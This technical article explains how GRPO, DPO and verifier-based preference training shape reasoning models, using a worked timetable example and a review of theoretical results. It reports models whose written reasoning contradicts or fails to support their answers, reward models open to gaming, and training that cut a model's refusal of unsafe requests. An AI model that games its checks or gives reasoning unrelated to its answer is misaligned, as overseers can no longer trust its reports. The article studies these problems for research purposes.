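# Preference training with verifiers as a remedy for the instability of outcome-only reinforcement fine-tuning

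## How outcome reward, preference pairs and verifiers train a reasoning model

Reinforcement fine-tuning is a stage of training in which a large language model writes several responses to a question, a checker scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more probable. Developers use it mainly for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The most common version, outcome-only training, scores the final answer and sometimes its format, but not the steps. Accuracy in mathematics and programming has risen a great deal with this method, but the written steps don't always improve too. They can become shorter or repetitive, or lead to a different answer from the one the model gives. Preference training with a verifier is one proposed remedy. A program or a second model checks the reasoning and marks one response as better than another,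 and the model then trains on such pairs without a numerical reward.

### What a reward changes

A language model produces text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training changes those probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes the stages of training as variations on one update rule. Each stage raises or lowers the probability of some text, and the stages differ in where the text comes from and how it is weighted. Pretraining uses trillions of tokens of existing writing and gives every token a weight of 1, whatever its quality. Supervised fine-tuning also uses a weight of 1, but on curated answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text itself and the weight depends on how good that text is, so the weight can be negative,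 which lowers the text's probability.

The *policy* is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses. A *rollout* is one complete response sampled from the policy during training. Its *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, is the text before the final answer. The *reward* is a number that a checker assigns to the rollout.

The source of that number has changed over time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a separate network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and an algorithm, usually Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits mathematics and code, a program determines the reward more directly by comparing the answer with a known solution or running the code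 against tests.

The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model whose training the Chinese developer DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the right tags. The content of the reasoning did not affect the score. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

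### Eight rollouts under GRPO

DeepSeek's algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), now a standard choice for this kind of training. For a question $q$ it samples a group of $G$ rollouts $o_1,\dots,o_G$ and obtains their rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$. It then gives each rollout an *advantage*:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The advantage of rollout $i$ is the difference between its reward and the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. PPO takes its baseline from a second network, the critic, which must predict success from a partial response. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) points out that this prediction is hard when the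 reward arrives only at the end. GRPO avoids it by comparing the rollouts with one another.

The advantage enters an objective that the optimiser maximises, averaged over questions:

$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with its current parameters $\theta$, and $\rho_i=\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_i\mid q)$ compares the probability of rollout $i$ now with its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, the version of the policy that produced it. The clip function removes the incentive to push that ratio further once it has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from 1 in the direction the advantage favours. The last term is a penalty for distance from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, an earlier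 copy of the model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. (Most papers write $\beta$ for $\lambda$; the separate letter keeps it apart from the $\beta$ of preference training below.)

Suppose the question is when a train arrives if it leaves at 14:50 and the journey takes 95 minutes. The policy produces eight rollouts, and four of them give the correct answer, 16:25. The checker assigns a reward of 1 to each correct answer and 0 to each wrong one, so the group's mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. A rollout with the correct answer therefore has an advantage of $(1-0.5)/0.5=+1$, and one with a wrong answer has $(0-0.5)/0.5=-1$.

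| Rollouts | Time the trace arrives at | Answer given | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| three | 16:25 | 16:25 | 1 | +1 |
| one, contradictory | 16:15 | 16:25 | 1 | +1 |
| one, with a slip | 16:25 | 16:52 | 0 | −1 |
| three | 16:15 | 16:15 | 0 | −1 |

In the contradictory rollout, the model adds up the minutes wrongly and reaches 16:15, but still gives the correct answer, 16:25. This rollout gets the same reward as the three sound ones, so the update makes the faulty sum more probable along with the right answer. In the rollout with the slip, the model makes no mistake until it swaps two digits at the end, and the update makes its correct sum less probable. Accuracy in this group is 50%. The *inconsistency rate*, the share of responses whose reasoning leads to a different answer from the one given, is two in eight. *Consistent accuracy*, the share of responses with a correct answer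 that follows from the reasoning, is three in eight.

Outcome reward can still guide reasoning. Correct arithmetic leads to right answers more often than faulty arithmetic, and most of the misplaced credit should average out over thousands of groups. It won't average out on questions the model can answer correctly regardless of what the trace contains, where the reward doesn't consistently push the reasoning in any direction.

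The size of the misplaced credit also depends on how hard the question is. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out the GRPO advantage for a right-or-wrong reward as a function of the success rate $p$: it is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for a correct rollout and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for a wrong one. At $p=\tfrac12$ these are the +1 and −1 of the example. If only one rollout in eight is correct, it gets about +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. Should that lone success be the contradictory one, its bad reasoning receives more than two and a half times the push it had in the even group. With seven correct out of eight the numbers reverse, and a single sound trace with a slip at the end would take the full −2.65. When all eight rollouts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the group carries no signal. (The formula then divides zero by zero,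 which implementations avoid with a small constant in the denominator.)

### The same rollouts as a preference pair

A verifier then examines the traces and labels one of the three sound rollouts *chosen* and the contradictory one *rejected*. Both gave the right answer, and GRPO treated them identically, so the pair isolates a difference in reasoning that the outcome reward could not measure.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a simpler alternative to RLHF, trains the policy on such pairs. Its loss, which the optimiser minimises, is

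$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h(y_w)-\beta\,h(y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad\text{where}\quad h(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The question is $x$, the chosen response is $y_w$ (for "win") and the rejected response is $y_l$ (for "lose"). As before, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference policy, here a frozen copy of the model from the start of training. The fraction divides the probability of a response $y$ under the policy by its probability under the reference, and its logarithm $h(y)$ is the response's *log-ratio*. The log-ratio is zero if the response's probability hasn't changed and positive if the response has become more probable. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over all pairs in the data, and $\beta$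 is a positive constant that controls how close the policy stays to the reference.

The policy and the reference start as the same model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)=-\log 0.5=0.693$. Suppose training then raises the chosen log-ratio to 2 and lowers the rejected one to $-3$. The sound response is now about 7.4 times as probable as it was, and the contradictory one about a twentieth as probable. With $\beta=0.1$, the argument of $\sigma$ is $0.1\times(2-(-3))=0.5$, and the loss falls to $-\log\sigma(0.5)=0.474$.

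A large shift in probability has therefore lowered the loss only modestly, because $\beta$ is small. Had it been 0.5, the same shift would have lowered the loss to 0.079, leaving little to gain from shifting further. With a small $\beta$, the policy can still lower the loss substantially by shifting further, so training can move it far from the reference.

Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient, meaning the direction and size of the update, raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is scaled by a weight that is large when the policy ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks as the ranking improves. They found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate. In the example, the weight starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.378 when the loss reaches 0.474.

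DPO in its original form trains on a fixed set of preference pairs. Rafailov and colleagues outline a procedure of sampling two responses per prompt from the reference policy, having people label them, and then training. A verifier can replace the human labellers without changing the formula, but the pairs then reflect what the verifier checks rather than what people prefer, so the result of training depends on what the verifier can detect.

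### Checking answers and checking reasoning

A *verifier* is any rule, program or model that checks a response, and the word covers tools with very different reach.

An *answer checker* evaluates a model's final output. Mroueh distinguishes matching against a reference answer, executing code, and testing a constraint such as a required format. These checks take little compute, and their results are hard to dispute within the range of problems they cover. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, identify two limitations. Such a checker needs problems with an accessible correct answer, and a single verdict at the end of a long trace gives very little information about the intermediate steps. A theorem prover checks every line of a formal proof, but it is still an answer checker if the proof is the model's final output, because it doesn't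 examine what the model wrote before reaching the proof.

A *process verifier* checks the reasoning, either step by step or as a whole, and need not be a neural network. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) has the model compose programs from typed building blocks and checks each step against the block's declared types, which requires no step labels. Free prose has no types, so the verifier is usually a language model that takes the trace as input and returns a verdict. For the train question, the instruction could simply be "state which time this reasoning leads to", followed by a comparison with the answer given. That would catch both the contradictory rollout and the one with the slip.

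A *process reward model* is a kind of process verifier that learns to score each reasoning step. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* objects that a learned model is again opaque and open to gaming, problems that verifiable rewards had removed at the level of the answer. The experiments on process rewards address how serious this becomes under heavy optimisation. A simpler problem is that the scores can mean different things. Liu and colleagues explain that the label on a training step can stand for local correctness (is this step right?) or for value (how likely is a right answer from here?).

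Most automatic labelling estimates a step's value, because this requires no human. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes how Math-Shepherd cuts the trace off after a step, has a model complete it $N$ times, and labels the step with the fraction of completions that reach the reference answer. A later method, PRIME, derives step rewards from outcome labels alone, without separate step labelling. In the contradictory rollout, Math-Shepherd would give the faulty sum a high label if the model tends to produce 16:25 anyway, because most completions would end in the right answer. A process reward model trained on such labels can therefore reward faulty reasoning that leads to the right answer, as the answer checker does, even though it scores every step.

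Even a perfect correctness scorer can also miss a fault. It would flag the wrong sum in the contradictory rollout. In the rollout with the slip, however, it might pass all the arithmetic without comparing the conclusion with the answer, unless its makers count the answer as a step. Whether a verifier can supply good preference pairs therefore depends on which fault the pairs are meant to correct.

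### Process feedback before GRPO

Concern about right answers from wrong reasoning predates today's reasoning models. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model at DeepMind on grade-school word problems, with feedback either on final answers or on the steps. They measured "trace error", the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step, as judged by human annotators. Final-answer errors were nearly equal (23.5% with outcome feedback, 22.3% for a model trained to imitate human solutions), but trace errors differed more. The lowest trace error for a model trained on final-answer correctness without first imitating human solutions was 12.4%, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based method.

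The size of the gap is uncertain. Each trace-error figure rests on only 200 problems, and the 12.4% could be as low as 2.1% if both annotators had to see a mistake or as high as 22.8% if one was enough. However, a model that first imitated human solutions and then trained on final answers had a trace error of only 3.7% when a reward model picked among its samples. Outcome reward seems to have done little harm to reasoning that was already sound.

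Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected 800,000 human labels on individual solution steps for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) and trained a process reward model on them. When used to pick the best of many sampled solutions, the model reached 78.2% accuracy on a subset of MATH, a set of competition problems, and beat a reward model trained on outcomes. Part of the advantage arose because final-answer grading gives a positive label to any solution that ends correctly, even one with faulty reasoning like the contradictory rollout. Outcome-trained reward models did better when a large process reward model supplied the outcome labels instead. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their result measures how well a verifier selects solutions and leaves open what happens to a policy trained against one.

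### What "reward-free" leaves in place

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) divides methods of learning from human preferences into reward-based ones, which fit a reward model and then optimise against it, and reward-free ones such as DPO, which use no explicit reward function. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) makes the same division. In this usage, "reward-free" describes the update. The DPO loss uses only the ranking of one response above another, not a numerical reward such as 1 or 0.7.

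Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO fits an implicit reward equal to $\beta$ times the log-ratio. In the worked example, the sound response ends with an implicit reward of +0.2 and the contradictory one with −0.3. Leaving out the separate reward model does not remove flaws in the preferences. Xu and colleagues prove that any policy PPO can reach by exploiting a flawed reward model also minimises the DPO loss on the same data.

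Someone or something still has to decide which response in each pair is preferred. In the example, reasonable people would disagree about whether the rollout with the slip is better than the contradictory one. A verifier that scores only reasoning would prefer the rollout with the slip, and training would make a wrong answer more probable. A verifier that ranks correct answers first would reverse the pair and reinforce the faulty sum. A cautious designer might discard the pair. The DPO loss works the same way with any of these choices.

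The ranking discards how much better one trace is than another. A trace with one clumsy sentence and a trace that contradicts itself count the same once each has lost to a better one. This protects training from a verifier whose scores have an arbitrary scale, but not from one that gets the order wrong. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) identifies weak robustness to noisy labels as the main barrier to replacing PPO with DPO on large, noisy data.

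### Four meanings of "unstable"

The claim that preference training is more stable than reward training goes back to the DPO paper, which calls RLHF "often unstable" and DPO stable. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* likewise reports steadier training with DPO than with PPO, which can be sensitive to its settings. Both papers compare DPO with PPO, which in RLHF typically uses a learned reward model and a critic. Outcome-only training with GRPO has no critic and replaces the reward model with an answer checker. It is unclear how much of DPO's reputation for stability carries over to a comparison with GRPO, and the answer depends on the kind of instability.

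*Collapse* is the most dramatic form of instability. Accuracy falls suddenly, the text turns incoherent, or the policy concentrates its probability on so few continuations that all rollouts look alike. The last of these is called entropy collapse, and *APPO* (2026), a paper on video reasoning, lists it among the known problems of GRPO, alongside noisy rewards. When all rollouts in a group succeed or fail together, their advantages are zero, so the policy learns nothing from their rewards. Stability also depends on the clip range. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, a clip range set too low cuts off the gradient for many tokens, while one set too high may destabilise training.

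*Variation between seeds* is the difference in results when the same recipe is rerun and only the random numbers change, which affects the order of the questions and the sampling of the rollouts. It can't be measured from a single run. If one method beats another by two points in one run each, but reruns of either method vary by three points, the comparison doesn't show which is better. Lightman and colleagues plotted the mean and spread over three seeds for their small reward models, and any claim about stability across seeds needs at least that much evidence. Variation between checkpoints of one run, or between nearby settings, should be reported the same way.

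*Drift in length* is a steady increase or decrease in how much the model writes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew throughout training, and DeepSeek counted this as a success because the longer traces contained more checking and more alternative approaches. In other training runs, traces shrink. A change in length is a fault only if the model drops useful text or adds useless text.

In the remaining sense of instability, accuracy rises while the reasoning gets worse. This is the hardest to notice because the usual training curve looks healthy. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured it with two quantities. For *causal importance*, they cut the trace off at every token in turn, made the model answer at that point, and recorded how far the probability of its answer differed from the probability after the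 full trace. A value near zero means the model would have given the same answer without the reasoning. For *sufficiency*, they deleted the answer from the trace and had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, work out an answer from what was left, once with the question and once without. If the two results agree, the trace is sufficient without the question.

Yu and colleagues applied outcome-only training to Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises. Causal importance fell on 19 of the tasks and sufficiency on 17. On a matrix-manipulation task, accuracy could improve while the traces shrank to vague plans with no intermediate results. They suspected that the model could solve many of these tasks without reasoning, and tested this by training it to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended low, direct answering did about as well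 or better. Misplaced credit fails to average out when the model can solve a task without reasoning.

The same experiment also narrows the criticism of outcome reward. Where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points, causal importance and sufficiency reliably rose too, which is consistent with the idea that outcome reward does not degrade reasoning when the task requires it. Neither measure tracks how often a model's answer contradicts its reasoning, however. A trace that clearly leads to 16:15 can count as sufficient, whether or not the question is shown, even if the model then answers 16:25.

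## What the mathematics of the training objectives predicts

Any reward that depends only on the answer reinforces the sound and the contradictory rollouts in the train example equally. Theorists have reached seemingly opposed conclusions about what happens to the contradictory rollout over a whole training run, mostly because they make different assumptions about the model and the reward.

### Equal rewards keep their odds

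Mroueh treats GRPO as a series of rounds. In each round the current policy produces rollouts, and the next policy is whichever one maximises the objective exactly. After round $n$ the policy is

$$\pi_n(o\mid q)=\frac{1}{Z_{n-1}(q)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o\mid q)\,\exp\!\big(A_{n-1}(r)/\lambda\big)$$

Here $A_{n-1}(r)$ is the advantage of a rollout with reward $r$ under the previous policy, $\lambda$ is the strength of the KL penalty, and $Z_{n-1}$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two rollouts with the same reward, the exponential and the constant cancel:

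$$\frac{\pi_n(o_1\mid q)}{\pi_n(o_2\mid q)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o_1\mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o_2\mid q)}$$

If the reference model was three times as likely to write a sound trace as a contradictory one, the trained model still is.

The success rate does change. Leaving out a small stabilising constant, Mroueh shows that it follows

$$p_n=\frac{1}{1+\frac{1-p_{\mathrm{ref}}}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{\lambda\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})}}\Big)}$$

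If the eight train rollouts reflect the reference policy's true proportions and $\lambda=1$, success rises from 50% to 88% after one round, 96% after two and 99% after three. Contradictory traces remain a quarter of the correct responses, so they grow from 12.5% of all responses to almost 25%. Rollouts with the slip, which also start at 12.5%, die out. Accuracy and consistent accuracy both nearly double, but the inconsistency rate stays at 25%. If all four wrong rollouts had been consistent, the inconsistency rate would have nearly doubled. Outcome-only training can therefore make contradictions more common without rewarding them more than other correct responses, because correct responses become more common and a fixed share of them is contradictory.

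Mroueh also proves that if this sequence settles, it settles at a success rate higher than the reference model's, unless the reference model's rate is 0 or 1. A question that the reference model never solves stays unsolved. The sequence doesn't always settle. In Mroueh's calculations, it diverged with $\lambda=5$ and a starting rate of 0.1%.

These results assume a right-or-wrong reward, no clipping, a penalty against a fixed reference and a policy that can take any distribution on each question. Mroueh relaxes only the assumption of exact maximisation, showing that small errors leave the final success rate close to the predicted one. A test on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, roughly matched the theory. One pass of training raised the mean success rate of a half-billion-parameter model from 21% to 37.5%. Success rates converged quickly on some questions, oscillated on others and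 barely moved on those that started at zero. A later version of Mroueh's paper adds a penalty measured against the previous policy. Each round would still multiply the probabilities of equally rewarded rollouts by the same factor, so the odds between them would stay fixed.

### Groups with nothing to compare

Suppose a group of $K$ rollouts contains $m$ correct and $n$ wrong ones. Without clipping, and leaving the KL penalty aside, *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) reduces the GRPO gradient for that group to

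$$g=\frac{\sqrt{mn}}{K}\,\big(\bar s^{+}-\bar s^{-}\big)$$

The vector $\bar s^{+}$ is the average gradient of the log-probability over the correct rollouts, the direction that would make them more probable, and $\bar s^{-}$ is the same average over the wrong ones. For a group of eight rollouts, the factor in front is 0.5 when the split is four to four and 0.33 when it is seven to one. When all eight rollouts succeed or all eight fail, the factor is zero and only the KL penalty acts, pulling the policy back towards the reference.

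Groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong are common on very easy and very hard questions. If the model solves a question with probability $p$, a group of $G$ rollouts is uniform in this way with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. For eight rollouts, this is under 1% at $p=0.5$, but 66% at $p=0.95$ and 92% at $p=0.01$. On a question the model has mastered, two of the eight traces may contradict their answers, and the outcome reward will not discourage them. A process verifier can still form preference pairs from such a group, which is the clearest mathematical argument for preference training with verifiers. The verifier could also rank the traces in an all-wrong group, although the update would then make one wrong answer more probable relative to another.

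### When right answers teach the right steps

The fixed odds follow from assuming that the policy can have a separate distribution for every question. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) starts from a more restricted model. The model generates a chain of $S$ steps, and at each step it selects one of a finite set of ready-made operations to determine the next token. A verifier checks only the final output. Training uses only successful rollouts and has no KL penalty.

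Barzilai and colleagues define the *task-advantage ratio* of an operation at a given step as

$$\rho=\frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{the model picks this operation})}{P(\text{success}\mid\text{the model picks another})}$$

They prove that the expected update favours the operation if $\rho$ is above 1 and suppresses it if $\rho$ is below 1. In the train example, three of the four traces that correctly compute 16:25 end in the right answer, compared with one of the four that compute 16:15. The ratio for the correct sum is 3, so outcome reward favours good arithmetic. If a model gives the right answer whatever reasoning it writes, the ratio is 1 and the expected update neither favours nor suppresses the operation. That would fit Yu and colleagues' finding that direct answering did about as well as reasoning on some tasks.

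The positive theorem assumes a uniform advantage, meaning that at every step the correct operation has a ratio of at least $1+\alpha$ and every wrong one has a ratio below 1. This must hold for all policies that are at least as likely as the initial one to pick the correct operations. The theorem also assumes that the correct chain always passes the checker, that no two operations ever propose the same token, and that learning at one step does not affect the choices at another. Under these assumptions, training finds a policy that passes with high probability. The number of updates grows with the square of the chain's length, is proportional to $1+1/\alpha$, and rises steeply if the initial model rarely picks the correct operations.

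The size of $\alpha$ depends on the problem. Barzilai and colleagues show that if each wrong step multiplies the chance of success by $c$, the probability of recovering from it, then $\alpha$ is at least $(1-c)/c$, however long the chain. This bound is 1 for $c=0.5$ and 0.11 for $c=0.9$. Their counterexample is parity, where the model must discover which of $d$ bits decide the sign of a product. A wrong selection still gives the right sign half the time, and a correct choice about one bit helps only if all the other choices are correct too. For a model that starts with no preference, $\alpha$ is $1/2^{d-1}$, or about one in 500,000 for 20 bits. Barzilai and colleagues doubt that ordinary reasoning problems are like this, because a wrong step in those problems usually lowers the chance of a right answer.

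Barzilai and colleagues also construct a tiny problem in which a weak model learns the worse of two answers. The input is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two digits, each a 1 or a 2. The checker accepts "1, 1" for either input but "2, 2" only for input 1. Suppose the model writes a 1 with probability $p$ at each step. After a first 1 it succeeds with probability $p$, and after a first 2 with probability $(1-p)/2$. The ratio of these probabilities, $2p/(1-p)$, exceeds 1 only if $p$ is above one third. They prove that a model whose $p$ starts above one third ends up always right, and one whose $p$ starts below it ends up right half the time.

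For input 1 in this problem, "1, 1" and "2, 2" earn the same reward, so Mroueh's idealised policy would keep their relative odds fixed. Here one of them disappears, because the same parameters govern both inputs and the results on input 2 favour one over the other. Language models also share parameters across questions. Training on questions where bad arithmetic fails could eliminate it on questions where it happens to pass, but a weak starting model could just as well learn to use it more widely. An outcome reward can therefore separate two traces with the same answer to one question only when training includes a varied set of questions, and which trace it favours depends on the starting model.

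### The case that outcome feedback is enough

The best-known theoretical defence of outcome supervision comes from Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*. They compare two kinds of fixed dataset. In both, a trajectory has $H$ steps. Process data list the reward of every step, and outcome data list only the total. Their method fits a function $\hat r$ for the step rewards by least squares, so that its sums match the recorded totals, and then hands the fitted rewards to any algorithm designed for process data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy $\pi$ satisfies

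$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)|\;\lesssim\;H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{off}})\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{|\mathcal D|}}$$

$J(\pi)$ is the policy's true expected reward, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is its estimate from the fitted rewards. $|\mathcal D|$ is the number of trajectories, and $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. The *coverage* term $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ is the largest ratio of how often $\pi$ takes an action in a state to how often $\pi_{\mathrm{off}}$, the policy that collected the data, did so. The symbol $\lesssim$ hides a constant. So with good coverage, learning from total rewards alone requires more data than learning from step rewards by at most a polynomial factor in $H$, whereas many researchers had expected an exponential factor.

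The theorem from Jia and colleagues is less relevant to reasoning traces than the paper's title suggests. It assumes that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards, so any fault that process supervision would penalise already lowers the total. An answer checker, however, gives both the sound trace and the contradictory one a reward of 1. Under the theorem, every step before the answer then has a reward of zero, and learning those zeros teaches the model nothing about arithmetic. Jia and colleagues compare two ways of learning the same goal, whereas the objection to outcome-only training is that it sets the wrong goal.

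The other difficulty is coverage. In a game or a robot's environment, many trajectories pass through the same state, which can make $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ exponentially smaller than the same ratio for whole trajectories. But a language model's state is all the text so far, so the last state contains the entire trajectory. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing DPO, that the two kinds of coverage are then essentially the same, so the exponential advantage disappears.

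*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to a learner that gathers its own data. Under a similar coverage condition, outcome feedback again requires only about $H$ times as much data as step feedback, and a similar guarantee holds for pairwise preferences. Without that condition, the gap can be much larger. The paper constructs two-step problems with $d$-dimensional rewards that a learner can solve in about $d^2$ episodes with step feedback, but that require a number of episodes exponential in $d$ with outcome feedback. It does not show that mathematics questions are among these problems.

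Jia and colleagues also warn against using values as step rewards in process supervision. A step's value is the expected outcome from there on, and rewarding each step by its value can select a policy that falls short of the best by a third of the maximum reward. Rewarding each step by its advantage, the change it makes to the expected outcome, leaves the best policy unchanged. Summing values rewards a promising position again at every step, while summing advantages rewards it once, when it is reached. Math-Shepherd's labels are values, so using them directly as rewards risks selecting a worse policy even if every label is accurate.

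### Deriving DPO from a penalised reward

DPO begins with the same kind of trade-off as GRPO. For a question $x$, the aim is a policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Define a candidate solution

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

with $Z(x)$ again making the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

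$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

The Bradley–Terry model of preferences sets the probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. Both responses answer the same question, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels in the subtraction. This makes the method practical, because computing $Z$ would mean summing over every possible response. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ and maximising the probability of the recorded preferences gives the DPO loss. The implicit reward is $\beta$ times the log-ratio, plus a per-question constant that the preference comparisons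 cannot determine.

Unlike an answer checker's score, such a reward can differ between two traces with the same answer. In the earlier example, with $\beta=0.1$, the rewards of the two traces ended 0.5 apart. That gap multiplies the odds of the sound trace over the contradictory one by $e^{0.5/0.1}$, or about 148.

The Bradley–Terry model suits human judges, who sometimes prefer the worse response, but a deterministic verifier ranks the same pair the same way every time. The preference probability is then exactly 1, which the model can match only if the gap in implicit reward is infinite. The loss on that pair therefore keeps falling as the gap widens and never reaches a minimum, and the KL penalty in the derivation no longer guarantees that the policy stays near the reference. In practice, the learning rate and the number of updates limit how far the policy moves.

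### How a good trace can lose probability

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. In the earlier example, the chosen log-ratio rose to 2 and the rejected one fell to −3. If the chosen one instead fell to −2 and the rejected one to −7, the difference would still be 5 and, with $\beta=0.1$, the loss would still be 0.474. But the sound trace would be only about 14% as probable as under the reference model, and the contradictory trace about 0.1% as probable. The probability lost by both traces must go to other responses, which may be better or worse.

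Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it *likelihood displacement* when the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls along with the loss. It appeared even when they trained on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03, but it shifted mostly to harmless variants such as "yes". When they trained the smaller OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. In a larger experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

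Razin and colleagues trace displacement to pairs of answers that the model represents similarly. The update moves the model's internal state along the difference between the vectors for the two answers. If the vectors are similar, their common part largely cancels, and what remains may point towards an unrelated or opposite answer. For longer responses, the researchers compute a similarity score from the model's internal vectors, summed over each response. They could identify the pairs responsible for displacement with this score, but not with measures based on shared tokens.

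This is awkward for pairs that a process verifier selects. The most informative pair would differ only in the faulty step, so it may well have a high similarity score. But shared wording alone does not determine the score, so a designer would have to compute it on the actual traces.

A common countermeasure adds a term that rewards the likelihood of the chosen response directly:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big],\qquad \gamma>0$$

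Of the two outcomes with a DPO loss of 0.474, the one in which the sound trace loses probability now has a total loss $4\gamma$ higher than the other. Razin and colleagues show mathematically why the term helps. In their refusal experiments, removing the pairs with high similarity scores worked better than adding the term, but experiments on reasoning are needed to show whether this holds there too.

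### GRPO as preference training

The gradient of the DPO loss is an average over pairs, $-\mathbb{E}[w\,(s^{+}-s^{-})]$, where $s^{+}$ and $s^{-}$ are the log-probability gradients of the chosen and rejected responses and $w$ is a positive weight. Minimizing this loss moves the policy along $s^{+}-s^{-}$, and the GRPO gradient is built from the same difference. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* concludes that the two methods are equivalent up to positive weighting when each whole rollout is rewarded as right or wrong and there is no clipping.

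Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude in *It Takes Two* that GRPO works by contrasting good rollouts with bad ones. If so, two rollouts per question should be enough, although the usual explanation of GRPO is that a large group gives an accurate estimate of the mean reward. In their experiments, groups of two retained 98.1% of the performance of groups of 16, with an eighth of the rollouts and 21% of the training time. A group of two is useful only when one answer is right and the other is wrong, which amounts to a preference pair labelled by the answer checker. The paper also explains that contrast steadies training because a right and a wrong rollout for the same question tend to have correlated gradients, so subtracting one from the other removes some of the noise.

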